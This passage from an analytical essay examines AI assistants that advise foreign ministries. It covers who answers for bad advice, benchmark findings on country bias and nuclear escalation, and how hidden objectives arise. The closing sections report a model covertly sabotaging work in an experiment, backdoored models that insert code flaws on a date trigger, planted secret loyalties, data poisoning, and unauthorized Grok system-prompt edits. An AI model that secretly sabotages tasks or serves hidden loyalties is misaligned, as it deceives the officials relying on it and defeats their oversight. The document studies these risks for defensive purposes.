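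Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* makes a related proposal for decisions on whether to use force. An AI oversight body would be part of the decision-making process, and its members would take responsibility for what an AI system produced, since the system cannot. This would at least give a parliament someone to question. But unless the members could inspect the system and stop its use, the government would only have appointed people in advance to take the blame for outcomes they could not control.

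### Responsibility shared with suppliers and integrators

The main argument for also holding the supplier accountable is that neither the officer nor the ministry trained the model. If a company knows its model tends to invent precedents and does not disclose this, it has contributed to the bad advice by any ordinary standard. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) adds a less familiar group, the integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They have to understand both the developers, who may know nothing about diplomacy, and the users, who may know nothing about models. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

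Müller and colleagues illustrate this with Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. In 1943 the Japanese trusted their encryption enough to transmit the full escort itinerary for a flight carrying Admiral Yamamoto. The Americans deciphered the message and shot the aircraft down. Teaching users to transmit as little as possible would have limited the damage, and Müller and colleagues count such training as part of integration. A sound language model can also be badly integrated, for example if it searches an archive that nobody has updated for a year or shows its summaries without links to the documents.

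The paper also points out a difference between codes and advice that matters for all three positions. If an enemy reads a message and acts on it, the code has failed. But nobody can establish what would have happened if a state had not gone to war, so it is often impossible to prove that the advice was wrong. A fair inquiry therefore has to concentrate on narrower things it can establish, such as whether the advice misreported a document or whether the ministry had ever tested the assistant on similar questions.

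Sharing responsibility more widely worsens the problem of many hands. The supplier can point to the ministry's settings, the integrator to the supplier's model and the ministry to both. Companies also do not answer to parliament as a minister does. A committee may be able to call their executives as witnesses, but it cannot dismiss them, and a company's obligations to the ministry depend mostly on its contract. A supplier also cannot reasonably answer for how a minister uses a forecast that the supplier never saw.

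The three positions conflict less than they appear to, because a signer can answer for checking, a ministry for deployment and a supplier for what it knew and disclosed. They conflict most when nobody can find out where an error came from. The strongest case is for the ministry to bear the consequences of that uncertainty, because it decided whether the system would keep logs and was in a position to negotiate for access to the supplier's information. Holding the signer responsible would punish the person with the least power to reduce the uncertainty, while holding the supplier responsible would let a ministry benefit from keeping poor records.

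### Parliament and other states

A minister can be responsible without being personally at fault. Under the British convention, ministers account to Parliament for what their departments do, including mistakes they knew nothing about. Whether they must resign is a matter of politics. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. The official inquiry later decided that blaming the government for Argentina's decision to invade would be unjustified, though it criticised some of the government's handling of the dispute and of its intelligence assessments.

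Using a model does not change a minister's duty to answer to Parliament. "The assistant recommended it" is no better an answer than "my officials recommended it", and perhaps worse, since officials can come and explain themselves. But using a model may affect how well a minister can perform this duty. A minister who wants to know why a memorandum predicted a mild reaction normally asks the person who wrote it. If that person can only say that the assistant predicted it, the minister has no useful explanation to give Parliament.

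Responsibility towards other states follows separate rules, set out in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make reparation. The conduct of any state organ, whatever its rank or function, is attributable to the state, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A foreign minister who orders an expulsion and a naval crew that boards a ship both act for the state.

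A model that gives advice therefore makes no difference to attribution. Nobody has to decide whether an assistant is an organ of the state, because people took the action that the other state complains about. Some international lawyers similarly see nothing in military AI more generally that is unique for the law of state responsibility. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, calls the state responsibility perspective on military AI relatively underexplored.

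A model could matter more to whether there was a breach. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, finds very little in international law on how careful a state must be in meeting its obligations on the use of force, but argues that it must at least act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. If that is right, a government that boarded a ship because of an unchecked chatbot answer would be in a weaker position than one that had compared the answer with the manifest. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state must intend to use force to break the ban on it. That dispute is important for automated defences that fire by accident, but much less so for bad advice, because a government that acts on a false report still intends its action.

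Most diplomatic decisions breach no international obligation. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state may expel a diplomat at any time without giving a reason. Expelling the neighbour's attaché would therefore be lawful even if the security service had accused the wrong country, though the neighbour might expel someone in return. But if the sanctions that the desk officer deleted breached a trade treaty, the state could justify them only as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps taken in response to another state's wrongful act. The Commission warns in its commentary that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the neighbour had not carried out the intrusion, the state that imposed the sanctions would be in breach, whether a person or a model had recommended them.

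### Two errors in the attaché case

Suppose first that the mistake is the officer's. The security service blamed the neighbour with moderate confidence, and the assistant kept that qualification in its page. The officer cuts the qualification when rewriting the opening and states as fact that the neighbour broke into the network. The minister expels the attaché. Two months later the security service concludes that a criminal gang was behind the intrusion.

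The officer is responsible for the false certainty. Whether the officer also helped to cause the expulsion depends on what the minister would have done with an accurate memorandum, and a minister who was determined to act anyway should not be able to blame the missing words. The office for cyber policy shares some of the fault because its job was to check the strength of the evidence. The legal department has a better excuse. A minister with any experience might have asked how sure the security service was, and the minister has to explain the mistake to parliament in any case. The supplier, the owner of the assistant and the chief AI officer are not to blame, and it would be false to describe the affair as "AI error".

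Now suppose the memorandum reports the attribution correctly but the assistant misreports a precedent. It predicts that the neighbour will respond with a single expulsion, and cites a cable about the last time this happened. In that cable the ambassador reported one expulsion on the first day and, a page later, the closure of a consulate. The assistant's summary omits the closure, and the officer never opens the cable. The minister expels the attaché, expecting little retaliation, and the neighbour closes a consulate again.

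The officer is still partly responsible, since the recommendation rested on this prediction and the cable was one click away. If the assistant had shown no link, or the officer had lacked permission to open the document, most of that responsibility would pass to the assistant's owner. Responsibility also depends on where the omission occurred. Retrieval often supplies passages rather than whole documents, so the model may never have received the second page. In that case, the owner and the integrators must explain why they did not guard against a well-known weakness. If the model had the whole cable and still left out the closure, the supplier should say how often this happens and whether it told the ministry. The chief AI officer should say whether anyone tested the assistant on predictions before staff began to rely on them.

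The clearing offices are less to blame in this version because they saw a plausible forecast in a colleague's memorandum and had no sign that it came from a model, although the cyber office might have remembered the consulate. The minister's duty to parliament is unchanged.

Both memoranda contain a false statement under the officer's name, so an investigator who had only the memoranda could not tell these cases apart. An officer who had cut the qualification could blame the assistant for the omission, and an officer whom the assistant had misled could not prove it.

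## Do models favour some countries or some kinds of action?

Checking the memorandum against documents could expose every error in the attaché case, but it may not expose a bias. If an assistant recommends expulsion more readily when the accused country is Russia than when it is Turkey, every memorandum can still be accurate and well argued, and the bias shows only when somebody compares many answers. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2024 and found biases towards certain countries and certain kinds of action, but the direction depends heavily on the model and on how the researchers ask.

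### Leans that nobody intended

Some languages supply far more of a model's training text than others. Meta reported that English made up almost 90 percent of the training text for Llama 2, a 2023 model, and Chinese 0.13 percent. If only one of two hostile neighbours has a large English-language press, a model trained on such a mix will learn about their dispute mostly in that country's words. For example, if that country calls its troop movements "patrols" and its neighbour calls them "incursions", the training text will describe them as patrols more often.

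*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that training datasets include Chinese state-coordinated media, and that further training on it can shift a model's answers. Even so, the American share of the internet seems to influence models strongly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about morals and values. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese changed this only slightly. These results may not carry over to foreign policy, since a model could give American-sounding answers about family life and still favour China's position in a border dispute.

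Fine-tuning can turn a mild taste into a habit. Suppose raters see pairs of equally accurate answers about a crisis, one recommending a firm response and one a cautious response, and pick the firm one 60 percent of the time. The usual method gives each answer a reward *r*, chosen so that

P(firm preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_firm − *r*_cautious))).

A 60 percent preference therefore means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then pushes the model towards higher rewards, while a penalty of strength β holds it close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, the optimal result is that the model's odds of giving a firm answer are multiplied by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.5, a model that gave firm answers half the time before training would give them 69 percent of the time afterwards. With β at 0.1, a value that developers often use, it would give them 98 percent of the time. Real training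 stops short of this optimum, but a slight preference for firm answers among raters could still produce an assistant that nearly always recommends action.

Fine-tuning also seems to affect which country a model sides with. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small open models before and after fine-tuning. They used short descriptions of 79 disputes, such as the shooting down of an aircraft that had crossed a border, and filled in the names of 28 pairs of countries. They asked the models which side had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They based their main results on the 31 disputes where the two answers usually agreed. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before fine-tuning, but afterwards favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced this preference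 but did not remove it.

In six of the seven model families, fine-tuning moved the answers in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. That is suggestive rather than solid, since seven coin tosses come out at least that lopsided one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent also cannot tell whether Alibaba wanted this result or got it as a side effect of training for something else. (The next section takes up preferences that somebody plants on purpose.)

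*PowerBench* (2026), by contrast, found that models leaned against the United States when the American side stood to lose power. It tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between people from different countries, and American and Chinese models leaned the same way. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to a model's bias, and a ministry would have to test the particular model it uses.

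The language of the prompt can also change which country a model favours. Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France when Bladon and Bent prompted it in English and favoured it when they prompted it in French. In tests about China, they also wrote the scenario and the question in different languages, and found that the scenario's language affected Mistral's answers more. An officer who asks in English but uploads a neighbouring country's newspapers in the original language might get a different answer from one who uploads translations. This evidence comes from one small model that often declined to pick a side in English, so it gives reason to check for the effect but doesn't establish a general rule.

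Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) kept the text of a policy fixed and changed only the foreign actor said to support it. Google's Gemini marked the policy down heavily because of its supporter, even when the policy was economic. A desk officer who describes a proposal as "backed by Moscow" may therefore change the model's assessment of it.

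### The CSIS benchmark

Research on these foreign policy leanings largely began with Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Wargames are cumbersome to repeat for every new model, so researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote a fixed set of questions instead.

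*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 100 in each of four domains: escalation, intervention abroad, cooperation and alliances. In one escalation scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void, and Actor B considers the matter settled. The model must advise A either to accept B's position or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers replaced the actors with real countries, which produced 66,473 questions. Each model answered by choosing a lettered option. The researchers calculated how often it chose each option within a scenario, then averaged across scenarios, so that a scenario that suited hundreds of pairs of countries would not count for more than one that suited only a few.

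The seven models, all from 2024, differed most on escalation. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B chose force more than 40 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so about 15 percent of the time. Models from the same family also differed. When a threat of force was added as a third option, Llama 3.1 8B chose actual force 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The differences between models in the other three domains were not statistically significant. All of the models recommended cooperation more than three-quarters of the time, whichever of the five main countries they were advising.

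Those five were the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India. The three most forceful models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, and no model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern largely held when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. Two short summaries, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* and *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, add France to the countries that received more escalatory advice. The technical paper doesn't report separate results for France, so that part of the finding is harder to check.

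Advising a country to fight is not the same as favouring it, so this pattern does not by itself show a pro-Western bias. A model that advises the United States to enter conflicts and China to avoid them could harm the United States more than a model openly biased against it. The pattern could come from the many books and articles about American and British military action, or from an assumption that powerful democracies use force for good reasons. CSIS attributes it to the training data, but the benchmark measured only the models' answers and cannot show the cause.

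### Newer tests by country

Much of the same team has since tested eight newer models on nuclear policy, and this time the models were least aggressive when advising the United States. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put each resulting prompt to each model five times. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four Chinese systems. On average they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear-armed states. France ranked with Russia, and China ranked just below the United Kingdom.

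This does not overturn the 2025 result, because a state with the strongest conventional forces has less need of nuclear threats. A model could therefore advise Washington to use force but seldom advise it to mention nuclear weapons. But a ministry could not assume that the older finding, that models push Western countries to escalate, applies to a current assistant advising on another kind of decision. Even the ranking of the models changed with the subject. Gemini was the model that most often chose not to escalate, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control 69 percent of the time.

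Neither benchmark has right answers to compare the models' answers with. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) tried to supply some from UN Security Council records. In the most convincing of their five tests, they had a model represent one of the five permanent members and vote on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, then compared its votes with the country's real ones. Predicting "yes" when the country had voted "no" scored +1, the reverse scored −1, and a mistake involving an abstention scored +0.5 or −0.5. A score of zero means that errors in the two directions cancelled out.

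| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |

All four models, including the Chinese Qwen3, overstated the three Western powers' support for resolutions. Part of this may be a general tendency to predict support, because most predictions for ten elected members of the Council were also too favourable. Still, such an error could embarrass a minister who tabled a draft after being assured of US support, only for the United States to veto it. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the newest ones may not make the same mistake to the same degree.

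The other tests are weaker than the title suggests. In one, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that the Council had adopted, told the model that a permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which one. Mistral Small named Russia about 89 percent of the time. They count this as bias because nobody had vetoed the resolutions, but the model had to name someone, and Russia was a sensible guess because it has cast more vetoes than any other member. Two further tests compare the models' opinions with a ranking of how cooperative each country is. Choi and colleagues built the ranking from votes, giving half a point for a "yes", nothing for an abstention and minus one for a "no", and then adjusted for who had proposed the draft. China ranks first in most categories. Someone who thought a veto could serve peace would set the weights differently, and the same model would look more or less biased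 as a result.

The US government has run a narrower test, which checks whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. In September 2025 its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of this kind about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. That result is useful to a ministry choosing between these models, but the test covers only Chinese narratives. An American model could get a perfect score and still repeat the US government's version of the Iraq war, and a ministry in a third country would want to know about both kinds of bias.

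### Crisis simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models over a series of decisions rather than asking for a single recommendation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers over 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

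Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. Most strikingly, no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing.

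GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The result still matters for a foreign ministry, where an ordinary prompt might say that the minister needs the analysis by evening.

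These rates are much higher than in the nuclear benchmark, where every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers. Repetition explains some of the gap, because the games averaged about 16 turns and a 2 percent chance on each turn would add up to a 27 percent chance over a game. The rest probably comes from the setting and from differences between the models. A player with territory to win, a rival to beat and a briefing about lost credibility has reasons to escalate that an adviser answering one question lacks. Payne's games are therefore good evidence of what models can do in a contest, but weaker evidence of what an assistant would advise a desk officer. The games also had no human players for comparison, and people have launched nuclear weapons in games as well.

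*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined whom models would harm in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. The study concerns tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all selected civilian targets in some simulations. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian casualties also rose as the conflicts went on, which single-question tests would miss. Drinkall concludes that selecting a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. That seems right for advice on force generally, and it suggests that procurement is less of a technical matter than ministries may suppose.

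### Swapping the names

A ministry could run a simple test of its own assistant. Suppose it writes 50 short crisis scenarios like the attaché case, each with a choice between protest and expulsion. Each scenario has two versions, identical except that the accused country is Russia in one and Turkey in the other. The ministry puts each version to the assistant ten times in fresh conversations, shuffling the order of the options, which gives 500 answers about each country. If the assistant recommends expulsion in 310 answers about Russia (62 percent) and 235 about Turkey (47 percent), the difference is 15 percentage points.

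Ten answers to the same crisis tend to resemble one another, so the ministry should not treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. For each crisis *i* it calculates

*d*ᵢ = expulsion rate with Russia − expulsion rate with Turkey

and then averages the 50 differences. If they have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√50, or about 4.2 points. A 95 percent confidence interval then runs from roughly 7 to 23 points. Counting all 1,000 answers as independent would narrow it to between 9 and 21, which would be false precision.

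Changing only the accused country in one test, and only the country receiving the advice in another, separates the effects of the two. If both are swapped at once, so that Russia accuses Turkey and then Turkey accuses Russia, a difference between the answers could mean either that the assistant is harsher towards an accused Russia or that it advises Turkey more forcefully than it advises Russia.

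The ministry could also run the test again with a paragraph of background in both versions, giving the accused country the same history of intrusions and retaliation. If the 15-point difference shrinks to two, it came mostly from the assistant filling in facts that the prompt left out. If it stays at 15, the name itself is probably the cause. Invented names do not fully solve the problem. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favoured the fictional "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and disfavoured "Bretherland", which sounds English.

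### Forced choices, wording and real differences

Most of these tests make a model choose a letter, which is not how ministers ask for advice. The CSIS benchmark recorded one piece of sensible advice as an escalation and a nearly identical one as a non-answer. In the first case, South Korea had noticed unusual movements by Brazilian forces, and a model had to advise it to start a war, threaten Brazil or back down. The model wrote in a fourth option, renewed diplomacy with defensive preparations, and added that it would pick the threat if it had to. Jensen and colleagues recorded a threat. When the countries were Kuwait and Russia, a model again wrote in diplomacy with defensive measures but declined to pick a letter, and the researchers recorded a refusal.

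Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of forced choices in the newer benchmark by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and 39 percent of the others. On arms control, every alternative the models proposed was a form of conditional cooperation, which the original options, cooperating or refusing, had left out. Yet for 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one of the two experts who coded them thought the proposal came closest to the model's usual answer. When Bladon and Bent let their models explain themselves before choosing, six of the seven still leaned the same way. Forced choices therefore exaggerate and simplify the models' leanings, but do not seem to create them. An action memorandum with boxes for "approve" and "disapprove" also forces a choice.

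A more serious difficulty is that models can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of an identical prompt agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8 points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. A model can still have a real lean when its answers vary, just as a loaded die gives different results on each throw. The random variation may matter more than the country's name to an officer who asks once, but it averages out for a ministry that sends thousands of prompts a year, while the lean remains.

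The hardest objection to answer is that countries differ, so advice to them should differ too. Pakistan's nuclear posture relies on the threat of early use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned that policy. Identical advice to the two countries would overlook this difference, so it would not show that a model is fair. The CSIS researchers called the differences between countries biases in 2025, but in 2026 they wrote that such differences are not bias without a neutral reference point.

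They are right about the word, but a ministry does not have to settle it before acting. An unexplained gap of 15 points is a reason to check which assumptions about Russia underlie the assistant's answers. The gap may reflect twenty years of headlines, or it may reflect a sound assumption, in which case the officer should see it and be able to cite a source for it.

### Neutrality for a ministry that serves one state

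A foreign ministry exists to advance its own country's interests, so an assistant that weighed a neighbour's interests equally would be doing the wrong job. Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unbiased model. One treats every group alike, which is the usual standard in research on race and gender, and the other describes each group as it really is. They prefer the second standard, realism, for states, arguing that states do behave differently.

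Forecasts should reflect how states actually behave. If a neighbouring country has closed a consulate after each of the last three expulsions, the assistant should predict another closure, even if the minister won't like it. Advice also contains judgements, which should be consistent across countries as well as realistic. If the evidence supports moderate confidence that a state carried out an intrusion, the assistant should report moderate confidence whether that state is an ally or an adversary. If it calls one country's airspace violation reckless and another's routine, it should have a reason for the difference. Only the recommendation should openly favour the ministry's own state, within the limits set by law.

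CSIS recommends tailoring models to an agency's strategic needs instead of using generic ones. This makes sense for recommendations, but supporters of tailoring tend to overlook a risk. A model fine-tuned on a ministry's past papers will learn the ministry's blind spots along with its doctrine. Officials would then see their own assumptions repeated in what looks like an independent source. National interest is also disputed, and voters and ministers settle it only for a few years at a time, so an assistant tuned under one government could keep recommending its policies under the next.

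Smaller ministries will usually buy a model built in another country and may have little power to change it, but they can still measure its biases. A clearing officer would learn far more from a finding such as "This assistant recommends expulsion 15 points more often when the accused country is Russia" than from a general warning that AI can be biased.

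## Could a model carry a hidden objective?

The country biases that researchers have measured may be unintended. But an assistant's advice can also be slanted because somebody wanted it to be, or because training left the model with an aim that its developer never noticed. Whether or not the model wants anything, it has a hidden objective if its answers consistently push towards one result and nobody has told the people who rely on them.

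Such a slant could reach a desk officer by four routes. A model can pick up an aim by accident in training, an insider or supplier can plant a preference in it, someone can change its system prompt, and outsiders can publish text for models to absorb in training or find in a search. Nobody has publicly reported that any of these affected a foreign ministry's advice, but this is only limited reassurance, because ministries disclose little about their assistants and their officials would have trouble recognising such a case. Three of the four routes have already led to undisclosed slants in systems that the public used.

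| Route | In deployed systems | In experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Aim learned by accident | Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions | A model secretly altered the work it was doing; traits passed between models through unrelated data |
| Planted preference | No publicly known case | Models favoured one politician, but only in certain conversations |
| Changed system prompt | Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Journalists reran old prompts and got different political answers |
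| Outside text | Chatbots repeated claims from pro-Kremlin websites | About 250 documents installed a hidden trigger |

### An aim learned by accident

Training rewards a model's outputs, and different behaviours can earn the same reward. If a ministry fine-tunes its assistant on whether officers accept its recommendations, the assistant could score well by finding sound options or by leaving out facts that would make officers hesitate. The ministry would not have asked for these omissions and could not detect them from the scores.

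*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) calls a model misaligned when its goals and actions deviate from what people intended, and compares such a model to an employee who misuses authorised access. Its examples come from research settings. In a more recent experiment of this kind, Anthropic examined how models behaved in a fictional AI research project and described covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing it or raising a concern. Several other models also intervened without permission, but disclosed what they had done. These models had wide powers to edit code, which an assistant that drafts memoranda lacks, but such an assistant would not need them to leave a sentence out of a summary.

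The clearest example in a deployed model is milder. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, before answering some political questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* quotes a line from the model's displayed reasoning on immigration policy, "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration." A question about mangoes prompted no such search. The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it arose from the model's information about its own origin. Users could see the search because Grok displayed its reasoning, but a desk officer who received only an assistant's finished page would not have seen it.

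Models can also inherit traits from one another. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on unintended traits. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as for a certain animal, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often.

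*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A Qwen model trained on ordinary number sequences named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model told to love Trump, it named him in about 78 percent. The preference was almost undetectable in the numbers. In a test with an animal preference, a statistical classifier trained to tell the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones did barely better than chance. But a Mistral model in the same study was almost unaffected by the training.

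Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons to doubt that the effect would survive in practice. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original table of numbers *W*₀ alone and adds a small correction,

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

in which *B* and *A* are narrow tables, *r* is their width and *α* sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and a width of 8, that means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed most strongly at moderate widths and not at all when they retrained the whole model. The system prompt mattered too. In one case a student named the wolf in 50 percent of answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training, and in 13 percent when they removed the prompt, against 9 percent before any training. A ministry that writes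 its own system prompt might therefore suppress an inherited trait without knowing it was there.

A ministry might also create the conditions for a hidden objective by fine-tuning its assistant on old memoranda, many of them drafted with that same assistant. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a student model trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary prose picks up the teacher's preferences, about as strongly when the prose contradicts the preference as when it is unrelated. The evidence so far mostly concerns teachers and students that start from the same model, as they would in the ministry's case. Still, a preference for wolves is very different from a foreign policy, and no experiment has passed on a preference for one side in a dispute this way.

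### A planted preference

Planting a preference means deliberately and secretly training a model to serve someone's interests. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish between a general political slant, a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears, and a secret loyalty, which leads the model to advance one actor's interests wherever it can. An assistant that favours its own ministry does not have a secret loyalty if it does so openly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with loyalties a company has documented, but not with those designed to escape notice.

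In a 2024 experiment, researchers built a backdoor into models by training them to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Anyone who tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have approved it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a secret loyalty to a person. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models did so about 70 percent of the time. The rate was at most 1 percent when a different politician stood to gain, and at most 2.5 percent when the user lacked the extreme views.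 Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants, and questioning them mostly failed to expose the loyalty, a problem discussed in the later section on audits.

The models in this experiment were small, and incitement to violence is much easier to recognise than a slanted memorandum. Nobody has yet shown a model that looks for ways to help its patron across many subjects and chooses its own methods. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats this broad kind of loyalty as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for it, though models have improved so fast that their judgement may soon be out of date. However, a model could give harmful advice on the attaché without so broad a loyalty. It would only need to play down the risks of confrontation with one named country, which is closer to what Lamerton and Roger built.

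Outsiders can rarely tell a planted preference from an accidental one, as with Qwen's preference for China. US agencies are among those best placed to check, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that they have every incentive to search for loyalty to a foreign state or a supplier, but not for loyalty to the executive branch itself. The executive also awards the contracts and chip export licences on which AI companies depend, so a company might do what it thinks the executive wants without being ordered to. The commentary gives no example of this happening. The risk would be greater in a country whose government owned the company that built the model.

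### A changed system prompt

Changing a system prompt requires no training and can alter every later answer at once.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI made such a change to Grok. When users of the social network X asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has promoted and that the South African government denies. Nearly two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had bypassed the company's code review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. The claim that an employee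 made the change comes only from xAI, which gave no motive.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, uploaded a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true and got an answer about white farmers in South Africa. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and, by mistake, made it appear far more often than intended. If she was right, users noticed the change only because of that mistake. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the response would have looked like Grok's ordinary opinion.

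It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. Users could find it because Grok's prompts were open to inspection, and after the May episode xAI promised to publish them on GitHub. That July, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic output on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the published history. A ministry that relied on a supplier's published prompt could therefore be reading different instructions from the ones in use.

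The New York Times tested the effect of smaller edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social questions, so the edits had a limited effect. A version for businesses, which ran without these edits, answered much more neutrally.

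The evidence that this has happened is stronger than for any other route, but nearly all of it concerns one company's public chatbot. A ministry that buys a business version and writes its own instructions is less exposed than a leader who opens the public app, which runs on whatever instructions its owner has set that day.

### Outside text that models absorb

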